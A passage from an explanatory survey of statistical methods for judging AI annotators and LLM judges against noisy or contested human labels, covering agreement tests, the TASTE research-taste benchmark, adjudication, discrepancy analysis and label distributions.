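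| Descriptions of tangram shapes | 50 crowd workers | 0.10 | 66% |

On eight datasets, at least one model passed. When the prompt included four examples, two models also passed on summaries. Results also varied within datasets. On skin lesions, every model passed on colour-related features, but the models did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

These passes depend heavily on the allowance. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four of the models, nearly all passed on every dataset when it was above 0.3. Below 0.05, all four failed on every dataset except restaurant star ratings. Most of the results therefore support the claim that a model can replace a rater, but not that it is better than one. To show that a model outperforms people, they recommend an allowance of zero and an independent answer key.

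The test can also pass bad models. In the summary dataset, the majority rating for factual consistency was 5 out of 5 for 89% of summaries, so a model that always answered 5 would tie with the humans on most items and pass. Giving more weight to items with rare labels reduces this problem. Comparing a model with careless raters can also make it look good, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well their raters agreed.

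A more basic limitation is that the test rewards agreement with the majority. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model that always gives the majority label does at least as well as every rater on every item. In the sarcasm example, the model that copied the majority would tie with three raters on every comment. It would beat the other two on the sarcastic comments because their labels, though correct, differed from the majority's.

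### The discrepancy ratio

Lovchinsky, Daks and colleagues (2020), in *Discrepancy Ratio*, compare how much a model disagrees with people and how much people disagree with each other. Written with the model on top, a simple version for labels is

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{average disagreement between the model and a rater}}{\text{average disagreement between two raters}}.$$

A ratio below 1 means the model is closer to the raters than they are to one another. For the five raters and the 90% accurate model above, the two rates are 26% and 32%, so the ratio is 0.81. For yes-or-no tasks, an evaluator needs only summary statistics of the labels, not the individual labels.

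Lovchinsky and colleagues applied their measure to two medical imaging tasks and reported that their models exceeded even the best human experts in the data. But the measure scores models and experts by how closely they match other people's labels, and a closer match does not show greater accuracy. In the sarcasm example, the copying model disagrees with a rater on 8% of comments on average, while the raters disagree with each other on 12%. The ratio of these rates is 0.67, although the model is less accurate than the raters.

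### When few items have several human labels

The alternative annotator test compares the model with one identifiable person at a time, so each person has to label a reasonable number of items that others have also labelled. Many projects don't have such data. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) checked an AI judge on 100 items. One person labelled 82 of them and another labelled 40, but only 22 were labelled by both. The judge agreed with the first person 93.9% of the time and with the second 90.0% of the time. The two people agreed on 20 of their 22 shared items, or 90.9%. With so few items, their underlying rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 99%. The data show that the judge usually agrees with both people, but not whether it agrees with people more or less often than they agree with each other.

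Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, offer a solution for datasets in which every item has at least three human labels, even if different people labelled different items. The group includes the three researchers behind the alternative annotator test. The new version never uses the raters' identities:

1. Draw a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and draw three human labels for each.
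2. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha, the measure of agreement described earlier, for these labels.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's label and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat the process several hundred times. The model passes if the second alpha stays above a minimum in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The minimum allows the model to increase disagreement by a tenth:

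$$\alpha_{\text{with model}} > \alpha_{\text{human}} - 0.1\,(1-\alpha_{\text{human}}).$$

If the human labels have an alpha of 0.60, the mixed labels need an alpha above 0.56. This would not have helped the workflow study, because none of its items had three human labels.

In simulations with known answers, 88% of models that were more accurate than the raters passed with 100 items, and 98% passed with 200. Fewer than 5% of models that were less accurate than the raters passed. These rates hardly changed when each simulated rater labelled only one item.

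Omar and colleagues then tested 18 models on 20 real datasets, 11 of which older tests could not handle. When asked to reason step by step, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations. In 12 of those 71, the model lowered human agreement slightly but stayed within the allowance. Choosing the best prompt for each combination raised the number of passes to 95.

Only one of the datasets, a collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10H, came with independent answers. People classified 94% of these photographs correctly. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test on an easy task, but people made so few mistakes that a model had little opportunity to copy those mistakes.

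The allowance grows as human agreement falls, so very noisy labels make the test too easy. In the simulations, a model answering at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also say that it cannot detect errors the model shares with the raters. The model in the sarcasm example would pass again, because replacing a person's label with the majority label makes the labels more consistent.

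### Claims about people and claims about panels

Researchers often describe a model as equivalent to another human rater. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, reports that its AI judge agreed with people on 82.6% of judgments, while people agreed with each other on 79.3%. It calls the judge "statistically indistinguishable from an additional annotator". At most, this result supports using the judge in place of a person. Even the case for that is weaker than it looks, because the annotators saw the judge's written evidence before labelling, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

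A fair comparison must also compare the model with individual raters if it compares people that way. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, like each of the five raters, and its errors are independent of theirs. It agrees with any one rater 68% of the time, just as the raters agree with each other, but it agrees with their majority vote 77% of the time. An evaluator who compares 77% with 68% will wrongly conclude that the model is better than the raters.

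*It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026) avoids this mistake in a study of how well AI models match pictures to descriptions. OpenAI's o3, an older model, agreed with each of three annotators at a kappa of 0.57 to 0.61, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.64 to 0.68. The study concludes that o3 is close to an additional annotator but not interchangeable with one, and keeps the human labels as its reference.

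A model can agree with the majority of human judges more often than a panel of people does and still be worse at the task. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) used AI models to look for faulty items in BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs that tests knowledge of grammar. The models agreed with the majority of a separate group of human judges 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a panel of five people. But the models found only 9% to 20% of the faulty pairs, while a single person found 47%. Only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a model that approved every pair would have agreed with the majority about 95% of the time. On F1, which does not reward approving everything, six of the seven AI validators scored below a single person, and the best one matched a single person but not a panel of three.

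Agreement is an even poorer guide to which rater is best. In the sarcasm example, the two raters who are always right agree with the others 85% of the time on average, while the three who misread sarcasm agree with the others 90% of the time. Ranking the raters by agreement would put the two best last.

Measuring agreement with the panel label cannot show that a model is better than the panel, because the panel would always score perfectly against its own label. To show that the model is more accurate, an evaluator needs some way to find out which was right when they disagree.

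## Improving the reference by discussion, adjudication and filtering

When a model and its human raters disagree and there is no answer key, an evaluator can try to improve the human labels. Raters can discuss their disagreements, another judge can settle them, or the evaluator can drop the doubtful cases. These methods can remove mistakes, but they also affect which cases the score covers and whose opinion it reflects.

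### A test of research judgment

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) combines discussion with filtering to test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody can look up which of two proposals is better before the research is done. Some evaluations measure how quickly papers gather citations, as *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) does, but *TASTE* uses the opinions of people in the field.

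Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. One question was how to anticipate attacks on a safety system that nobody had designed tests for. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals, four researchers to each. A score of 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and 5 meant the level of an experienced full-time researcher. For each question, the researchers also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements, and could revise their scores afterwards.

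Discussion can produce conformity as well as correction. A researcher who gives in to a more forceful partner will agree with that partner perfectly, even if the partner is wrong. Baig and colleagues therefore compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had taken no part in the discussion. These are the results for proposals that answer the same question, where coin-flipping would give 50%:

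| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The main result, a rise in agreement from 53% to 68%, compares all preferences before the discussion with only the strongly confident ones after it. Across all preferences, agreement fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among strongly confident preferences it rose from 59% to 68%, but with 70 comparisons before and 58 after, that rise is only about one standard error and could easily be chance.

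Baig and colleagues offer two more pieces of evidence that discussion helped. Averaging the confident researchers' original scores with their partners' gave 57% agreement, so any benefit from discussion was more than the usual benefit of averaging. And all seven researchers who still had strongly confident preferences after discussion agreed with outsiders more on those than on their original preferences. But that comparison again mixes the effects of discussion and confidence, and six of the seven had eight comparisons or fewer.

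### What the researchers disagreed about

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, classify the main cause of 129 disagreements:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique would generalise | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
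| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

A short conversation can correct a misreading or make someone aware of an earlier paper. It is much less likely to resolve disagreements that stem from the two most common causes, which together account for 44% of the disagreements.

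In one discussion, two researchers compared proposals about jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. One favoured a simple study of whether jailbreaks leave detectable traces, because it seemed a natural first step. The other found that study unoriginal and preferred a different proposal. After explaining their reasons, both kept their rankings, although the first researcher now gave the two proposals the same score. A third researcher could have broken the tie, but that would not have shown who was right.

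### From 353 preferences to 92 pairs

After discussion, the researchers had 353 preferences between proposals that answered the same question. They were strongly confident about 65 of these, but their scores for the two proposals differed by at least two points in only 19 of the 65. Requiring that gap raised agreement with outsiders from 68% to 83%, but left far too few pairs for a benchmark.

Baig and colleagues therefore added pairs of proposals written for different questions, which they could compare because every proposal had an overall score. This gave 166 pairs. One proposal appeared in 40 of them, so they limited each proposal to ten appearances. The final benchmark has 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

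The filter uses only the confidence and scores of the researcher who supplied the label, so other researchers' agreement can still be used to check that label. If Baig and colleagues had kept only the pairs on which researchers agreed, human agreement would have been 100% by construction.

That agreement was hard to estimate because often no outside researcher had scored both proposals in a pair. Baig and colleagues compared one outsider's score for each proposal and found that the comparison supported the label 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where an outside researcher had scored both proposals, they report 83% agreement.

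### What a score of 60% implies

Nineteen models scored between 41% and 60% on the benchmark. Fable 5 scored highest at 60%, and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 59%.

If the researchers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the formula from the discussion of human ceilings turns 77% agreement into an accuracy of

$$r = \frac{1+\sqrt{2 \times 0.77 - 1}}{2} = 0.87.$$

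A perfect judge would therefore score only 87%. If Fable 5's errors are also independent of the researchers', its accuracy $m$ satisfies $0.60 = 0.87m + 0.13(1-m)$, which gives 64%. The researchers lead the model by 17 points in raw score and 23 points in estimated accuracy.

Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points, so Fable 5's accuracy could be between 50% and 77%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many pairs share a proposal and so are not independent. The human figure also depends on which pairs Baig and colleagues dropped to enforce the ten-appearance limit. When they dropped pairs at random instead, human agreement ranged from 70% to 82%. That range would put the researchers' accuracy between 82% and 90%, but would move Fable 5's by only two points either way.

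Four proposals still appear in ten pairs each. Removing them leaves 52 pairs, on which human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The same calculation then gives an accuracy of 82% for the researchers and 69% for Fable 5, so the gap shrinks from 23 points to 13.

The assumption of equal accuracy is doubtful too. Baig and colleagues chose labels from researchers who felt strongly confident, but checked them against researchers with any level of confidence. The labels are therefore probably more accurate than the researchers who checked them. If errors are independent, the results for different label accuracies are:

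| Accuracy of the labels | Accuracy of the other researchers | Accuracy of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 77% | 60% |
| 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 87% | 87% | 64% |
| 80% | 95% | 67% |

The researchers lead by at least 17 points in every row, so their advantage doesn't depend on equal accuracy, though it does depend on independent errors. All ten researchers came from either MATS, an AI safety fellowship, or Constellation, a research centre, and they may share opinions about which kinds of project are worthwhile. Shared opinions would raise their agreement with the labels without making them more accurate, and a model with different opinions would look worse than it is. One researcher also supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so the score partly measures whether a model shares that person's taste.

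One result does fit the idea that some of the labels are wrong. Fable 5 matched 64% of the labels that a majority of outside judgments supported and 56% of those that a majority opposed. But the second group had only 16 labels, so the difference is weak evidence.

### Presentation order, visible questions and personal taste

Some models' answers depended on which proposal came first. Reversing the order changed the least consistent model's stated probabilities by an average of 25 percentage points. Fable 5's changed by 4 points, no more than when the same order was repeated. Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to score lower.

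Showing the research question had a larger effect on Fable 5. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answer the same question. Fable 5 matched the label on 31% of these pairs with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. On the other 74 pairs, it matched 69% with the questions visible and 61% with them hidden.

This is probably because Fable 5 and the researchers were judging different things. The instructions told both the researchers and the models to focus on a proposal's merits rather than on how well it answered the question. But on same-question pairs, 42% of the models' explanations relied mainly on how well the proposals answered the question, compared with 5% on other pairs. Hiding the question improved 16 of the 19 models on same-question pairs. The size of the effect is very uncertain because there were only 18 pairs.

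The models also weighted the qualities of a proposal differently from the researchers. Baig and colleagues separately asked Fable 5 which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. Its answers about novelty correlated at 0.36 with the researchers' labels but at only 0.12 with its own choices. For importance, the correlations were 0.23 with the labels and 0.75 with its own choices. So Fable 5 seems partly able to recognise the novelty that the researchers rewarded, but it gave that novelty much less weight. Researchers also disagreed with one another about how to weight these qualities, and it is hard to call either side's weighting a mistake.

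In the main test, models were asked to predict which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. When they were asked for their own opinion instead, Fable 5 still scored 60%, but Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%. In another version, the prompt included examples of the researchers' ratings and comments, and Kimi K3 reached 66%. The models' explanations suggested that they were learning shortcuts from these examples, such as which techniques a given researcher liked. Baig and colleagues left the examples out of the main test because a model can predict a person's taste without being good at judging research.

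### Too little time for both sides

Some readers objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. The models wrote fairly short chains of reasoning and could not search the web for earlier work. Readers also pointed out that the researchers, unlike the models, could discuss their judgments. The 77% is therefore the figure for researchers who had talked to a partner.

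There is some evidence for this objection on both sides. Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest, although most other models did not clearly improve with effort. In a separate exercise, researchers compared proposals written by people with proposals written by Claude, but did not discuss them or rate their confidence. They preferred each kind about half the time, but they also agreed with one another only about half the time, so their preferences may have been mostly noise rather than a sign that the two kinds were equally good. Baig and colleagues concluded that the researchers had needed more time and a discussion.

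In Baig and colleagues' results, newer models were not consistently better. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, scored 51%, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model released nine months earlier, scored 56%. All three of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models scored 48%. With 92 pairs, a score slightly below 50% can be due to chance. A score reliably below 50% would mean that the model can tell the proposals apart but tends to prefer the ones these researchers reject.

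Weak results on this benchmark also don't show that models lack research judgment in general. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scored models by the results of the experiments they designed rather than by agreement with experts, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human attempts. But those tasks started from a fixed research problem, whereas Baig and colleagues tested whether models could tell which projects were worth starting.

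### What filtering hides

Filtering makes labels more accurate by removing cases where they are likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, two raters who are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors agree on 68 of 100 cases, and are right on 64 of those. Removing the other 32 cases raises the accuracy of the labels from 80% to 94%. If the raters always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every case, and the filter would remove nothing.

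The cases that remain are usually easier, and a model that does well on them may do badly on the rest. Suppose half the cases in a test are clear and half are hard. The labels are right on 95% of the clear cases and 60% of the hard ones. Model A is right on 90% of the clear cases but only 50% of the hard ones, while model B is right on 80% of both. If errors are independent within each group, the expected results are:

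| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy on all cases | 70% | 80% |
| Score on clear cases only | 86% | 77% |
| Score on all cases | 68% | 66.5% |

Filtering out the hard cases puts A, the worse model, nine points ahead. Keeping them doesn't correct the ranking either, because their labels are so noisy that B's measured advantage nearly disappears. On the hard cases alone, B is 30 points more accurate than A but scores only six points higher, 56% to 50%.

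An evaluator who knew how accurate the labels were on hard cases could correct B's score on those cases to (0.56 − 0.40)/(0.60 − 0.40) = 80%. But the correction multiplies any sampling error by five, so it requires a large number of hard cases. Otherwise, the evaluator needs better labels for the hard cases or has to limit the conclusion to clear ones.

Baig and colleagues had little choice but to filter, because agreement on most of their original preferences was close to chance. But their benchmark consists of pairs in which one researcher felt sure and saw a large difference in quality, so it can't measure how well a model would choose between two plausible projects, which is often the decision a research group faces.

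A confidence filter selects raters as well as cases. Before the limit on repeated proposals, one of the ten researchers had supplied 110 of the 166 labels, and four had supplied none. People differ in how readily they say they are confident and how widely they spread their scores, so such a filter gives more influence to bold raters, whether or not they are more accurate.

### Adjudication

Adjudication keeps the difficult cases and puts more work into them. In its simplest form, two raters label every case and a third person settles the disagreements. With the two 80% accurate raters above, the third person would see 32 of 100 cases. If that person is also right 80% of the time, the final labels are right in 64 + 0.8 × 32 cases, or about 90%. A majority vote of three such raters is equally accurate but takes 300 labels instead of 232.

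A specialist who is right 95% of the time would raise the accuracy to 94%. Even a perfect adjudicator could not raise it above 96%, because the first two raters agree on the wrong answer in 4 cases and nobody looks at those again. If the raters shared more of their mistakes, so that both were wrong in 10 cases, the limit would be 90%.

In another form of adjudication, raters discuss each disagreement until they reach a consensus. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2018), in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*, studied this method on retinal photographs, which doctors use to grade diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels caused by diabetes. Retinal specialists graded the images independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed. Krause and colleagues judged an AI system and a group of ophthalmologists (eye doctors, but not necessarily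 retinal specialists) against this consensus.

The ophthalmologists' majority vote missed about one in six of the cases of moderate or worse disease that the specialists' consensus identified (sensitivity 83.8%, specificity 98.1%). Krause and colleagues examined 193 discrepancies between the vote and the consensus. The most common causes were missed microaneurysms (36%), which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels, image artefacts (20%) and misclassified haemorrhages (16%).

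Missed microaneurysms show why discussion can do better than voting. Suppose each of three graders independently has a 60% chance of noticing a tiny lesion. At least two of them notice it 65% of the time, so a majority vote misses it in about a third of patients. At least one of them notices it 94% of the time, and in a discussion that person can point it out to the others, who can then recognise it in the image. Discussion can help in the same way when someone has misread a research proposal, but not when people disagree about the value of novelty.

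A persuasive grader can also convince colleagues that a speck of dust is a lesion. To find out how often this happens, an evaluator could give the same images to a second panel that works separately, as Baig and colleagues checked each pair of researchers against another pair.

The comparison with the ophthalmologists does not isolate the effect of discussion, because the consensus came from doctors with more specialised training. Individual specialists agreed with the consensus at a kappa of 0.82 to 0.91, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the ophthalmologists. But the specialists' own grades had helped form the consensus, which gave them an advantage. Everyone also worked from photographs, so the consensus could not include damage that was not visible in them.

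Adjudication is expensive, but developers may not need much of it. Krause and colleagues used a small set of adjudicated images to tune their AI system, which they had trained on a much larger set of images with ordinary grades. The chance that it would rank a patient with at least moderate disease above one without it rose from 93.4% to 98.6%. They also switched to higher-resolution images, so adjudication does not account for all of the improvement.

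### Rechecking only the disagreements

An evaluator with a limited budget may ask an expert to recheck only the cases where the model and the reference disagree. Medical researchers call this *discrepancy analysis*, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues note that experts usually advise against it because its estimates are biased.

The bias appears even if the adjudicator never makes a mistake. In the 100-case example, where the model was right in 90 cases and the reference in 80, they disagreed in 26. A perfect adjudicator would side with the model in 18 of those and with the reference in 8. The evaluator adds the 18 to the 74 agreements and reports an accuracy of 92%, although the model is right only 90% of the time. The extra two points come from the two cases where the model and the reference made the same mistake, which the adjudicator never saw.

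For yes-or-no questions and a perfect adjudicator, the general rule is

$$\text{reported accuracy} = \text{true accuracy} + \text{share of cases where both are wrong}.$$

The method therefore inflates the scores of models that copy the reference's mistakes. If the reference shared all ten of the model's errors, the evaluator would report 100%. The copying model described earlier was right in 78 cases and shared 18 of its 22 errors with the reference. Rechecking its disagreements would give it 96%, so it would still rank above the better model at 92%. The method can also only raise a model's score, because an adjudicator who sees only disagreements can change apparent errors into correct answers but not the reverse.

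Disagreements can still show whether the model or the reference is more accurate. The reference's reported accuracy is also two points too high, at 82% instead of 80%, so the ten-point difference between them is correct. Cases where both are right or both are wrong add equally to the two totals, so they don't affect the difference. In a real test, the evaluator must also allow for chance, because even if the model and the reference were equally accurate, 26 disagreements would split 18 to 8 or more unevenly about 8% of the time.

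For the same reason, an evaluator comparing two models should recheck the cases where the models disagree with each other, not the cases where each disagrees with the reference. Rechecking only disagreements with the reference misses the mistakes a model shares with it, and one model may share more of these than the other and so get more undeserved credit.

An imperfect adjudicator makes the comparison of model and reference less reliable. If the model is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements and the reference in the other 8, an adjudicator who picks the wrong side at random 20% of the time credits the model with about 16 and the reference with about 10. The model's lead shrinks from ten cases to about six. An adjudicator who knows which answer came from the AI may favour or distrust it, which could create a lead or reverse one. Hiding the source of each answer reduces that risk.

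To estimate the model's accuracy, the evaluator has to recheck a random sample of the agreements as well as the disagreements. Suppose the model and the reference agree on 740 of 1,000 cases and disagree on 260. An expert rechecks all the disagreements and finds the model right in 180, then rechecks 100 randomly chosen agreements and finds 3 wrong. At that rate, about 22 of the 740 agreements are shared errors, so the model is right in about 180 + 718, or 898, of the 1,000 cases. This estimate of 89.8% has a standard error of about 1.3 points and required 360 expert labels instead of 1,000.

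Finding no errors in the sample would not prove that all the agreements were correct. If 3% of them were wrong, a random sample of 100 would miss every error about one time in twenty. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe modified versions of discrepancy analysis that recheck some agreements, but say researchers still need to establish whether these remove enough of the bias. Random sampling removes the bias only if the expert's answers are correct. If the expert makes the same mistakes as the model and the reference, rechecking more agreements will not reveal them.

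## Labels on which competent people reasonably disagree

Adjudication only works if there is a right answer for a better judge to find, and some cases may not have one. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 opinions on whether a caption about a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute implies that the person is falling to safety. Fifty people said it definitely does and fifty said the caption leaves it open, so one more opinion would create a majority without showing which answer is right.

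*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that researchers should keep variation in human labels instead of discarding it. But carelessness can also cause disagreement. Suppose five people judge whether a comment is toxic. One clicks the wrong button. Another can't tell whether the comment is a joke, because the text is ambiguous. A third thinks politicians are fair targets for insults, which is a difference in values. A fourth doesn't know whether "toxic" covers swearing at nobody in particular, because the question is underspecified. The evaluator should discard the wrong click, supply more context for the possible joke and define "toxic" more precisely, but the difference in values would remain.

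### Asking the same people twice

Suppose 60% of raters call a comment toxic. It may be that every rater is unsure and would say "toxic" six times out of ten. Two answers would then agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), whether they came from different raters or the same one. It may also be that 60% of the raters always say "toxic" and the rest never do. Two raters would still agree 52% of the time, but each rater would always agree with herself. To tell these cases apart, the same raters have to label the comment a second time.

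Most cases fall somewhere in between. For yes-or-no labels,

$$\text{stable share of disagreement} = 1 - \frac{\text{how often raters contradict themselves}}{\text{how often two raters disagree}}.$$

If raters contradict their own earlier answers on 10% of items and disagree with each other on 30%, two-thirds of the disagreement comes from stable differences between people. This assumes that raters have forgotten their earlier answers and haven't changed their minds.

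*Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022) had annotators score ambiguous pictures, then repeat some of the work five months later. Their scores correlated with their own earlier scores at 0.79 and with other people's at about 0.67. If we treat these correlations as rough shares of variance, annotators' inconsistency with themselves accounts for 0.21 of the variation and stable differences between annotators account for 0.12, so about a third of the disagreement reflected real differences in judgment.

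A careful rater can still contradict herself. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven functions, such as "disruption" or "negotiation". The expert did this three times, with gaps of five weeks to ten months. The segment boundaries were fairly stable, with kappas of 0.47 to 0.73, but the labels had kappas of only 0.17 to 0.29, although the expert had invented the labelling scheme. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same function one step earlier or later than before, whereas a careless reader would probably have scattered the changes more widely. This suggests that people may change their answer because two neighbouring answers both seem reasonable, though a study of one reader can't show how common this is.

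Stability doesn't prove that a rater is competent either. The raters in the earlier example who thought sarcasm was always harmless would give the same wrong answers every time. Asking raters for their reasons can help. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), annotators explained their labels for pairs of sentences, then reviewed their own explanations and one another's. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after removing the labels that annotators rejected when reviewing their own work, and to 0.69 after also applying the peer reviews. The first rise is better evidence of error because people were withdrawing their own answers. Peer review can also remove a reasonable minority view. Of 153 rejected "neutral" labels, 92 were rejected only by other people.

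Annotators' reasons for their labels can also show disagreement that the labels don't. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found that in about 13% of its data, people chose the same label but understood the text differently.

### Scoring a model against the split

An evaluator who believes that a split is real can keep the *label distribution*, the share of raters who chose each answer, and score the model's stated probabilities against it. The usual measure is *log loss*. If a share $p$ of raters says yes and the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$, its expected loss against a randomly chosen rater is

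$$-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q).$$

Lower is better. For a case split 60 to 40, the results are:

| Model's probability of "yes" | Chance of matching a random rater | Expected log loss | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 60% | 1.85 | 1.18 |
| 0.60 | 60% | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.40 | 40% | 0.75 | 0.08 |

The first two models have the same accuracy, since both answer "yes". But the one that reports the actual split has a much lower log loss. Even the model that leans the wrong way, at 0.40, has a lower log loss than the one that picks the majority answer with near certainty. The last column is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero only if the model reports the split exactly.

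At an even split, accuracy can't even tell an expert from someone who labels at random, as Elangovan and colleagues point out.

### How many raters a distribution needs

Five raters are too few to reveal how a population divides on one item. If 60% of people would say yes, these are the results for panels of different sizes:

| Raters | 95% margin of error for the share | Chance that the majority says yes |
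|---|---|---|
| 5 | ±43 points | 68% |
| 25 | ±19 points | 85% |
| 101 | ±10 points | 98% |
| 401 | ±5 points | over 99.9% |

Unanimity among five raters is also weak evidence that people in general agree. If 80% of people favour an answer, five random raters will all choose it about a third of the time. *Ecologically Valid Explanations* found varied labels even on 12 items whose labels had been unanimous in MNLI, the sentence-pair dataset described earlier.

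Nie and colleagues built ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. These include 3,113 items from SNLI and MNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of these SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. In one case, three of the five original annotators had decided that a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said this was uncertain.

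The workers were screened with easy questions and then checked repeatedly with hidden ones, but they still got only about 92% of the nearly unanimous questions right. A 93-to-7 split may therefore be full agreement plus a few slips, but slips at that rate can't explain a 50-to-50 split.

To check whether the splits were repeatable, Nie and colleagues had new people label 200 items from each source another 100 times each. They measured the gap between the two panels with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, the square root of the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint. The average distance was 0.061 for SNLI and 0.070 for MNLI. Sampling error alone would produce about 0.06, so the panels matched almost as closely as panels of that size can. With five labels per item, even a model that predicted the true split exactly would appear to be roughly 0.15 to 0.20 away from the observed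 one.

An evaluator who only wants to compare models needs far fewer labels per item. A single random rater's label gives the right log loss on average, so one label on each of 5,000 items can rank two models well. But having one label per item gives almost no information about which items are contested.

### How well models predict human disagreement

Nie and colleagues compared nine models from 2018 to 2020, such as BERT and RoBERTa, with the distributions from the 100 labels. These are the average Jensen–Shannon distances:

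| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| Closest model | 0.220 | 0.306 |
| A second panel of 100 people | 0.061 | 0.070 |

On the MNLI items, no model matched the distribution of human answers better than giving all three answers equal probability would. More accurate models did not always match it more closely. BERT-base came closest, but had the second-lowest accuracy. Nie and colleagues had trained these models on single labels, which encourages a model to be confident even where people are divided.

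Those models are now outdated, but recent research still finds a gap. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises recent work as showing that language models' label distributions partly match human disagreement, and that how closely they match depends on the model. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title. So a model that usually picks the most common answer may still poorly estimate how many people would reject that answer.

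Models tend to have trouble with the same texts as people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with one human coder at a time, holding that person out of the group. In the studies where people were more reliable, average agreement fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The paper concludes that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts or instructions rather than from errors peculiar to the models. But agreement with a held-out person would fall on such texts for almost any model, so the drop doesn't show that the models could predict how people would split.

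Running one model many times may not reproduce the split either. In Shvets's experiment, three families of recent models repeated their own labels with kappas of 0.50 to 0.85, far above the expert's, partly because the expert's attempts were months apart. A model's probabilities can still be useful when its spread is wrong. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found that averaging a judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, consistently worked better than taking its most probable score.

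### Keeping the uncertainty in a diagnosis

A skin condition has a cause whatever doctors think of it, but photographs may not reveal which. Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, studied classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions on the basis of three photographs. Several dermatologists had ranked the likely conditions for each case. Earlier evaluations merged the rankings and took the top condition as the answer. Stutz and colleagues kept the uncertainty instead:

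1. Treat the rankings as evidence of how probable each condition is, and draw 1,000 sets of probabilities consistent with them.
2. In each draw, take the most probable condition as the answer and check whether it is among the classifier's top three.
3. Average the results to get an accuracy, and use their spread to show how much it depends on the uncertain labels.

In one case, the two leading diagnoses from six dermatologists' rankings were haemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Classifier A listed haemangioma but not melanoma, and classifier B listed both. If the answer key listed only haemangioma, both classifiers would get full marks. When the scoring accounted for uncertainty about the diagnosis, A scored 70% under one statistical model of the rankings and 52% under another, while B scored 100% and 99%.

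The top condition was significantly uncertain in at least a quarter of all cases. Accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws, and the single-answer method usually overestimated accuracy. Stutz and colleagues also tested whether the classifiers could identify the two or three most probable conditions as a set. Scores fell sharply, and the ranking of the four classifiers changed. This matters for patients because the second most probable condition may be the one a doctor most needs to rule out.

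The size of these effects depends on how much the evaluator trusts the dermatologists, which is a setting in the method. Stutz and colleagues tried a range of values because they had no way to tell which was right. If the evaluator trusts the dermatologists completely, the uncertainty about their rankings disappears, even if the rankings are wrong. Adding more dermatologists would also reduce this uncertainty, but a photograph might still fit two conditions.

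### When one person accepts two answers

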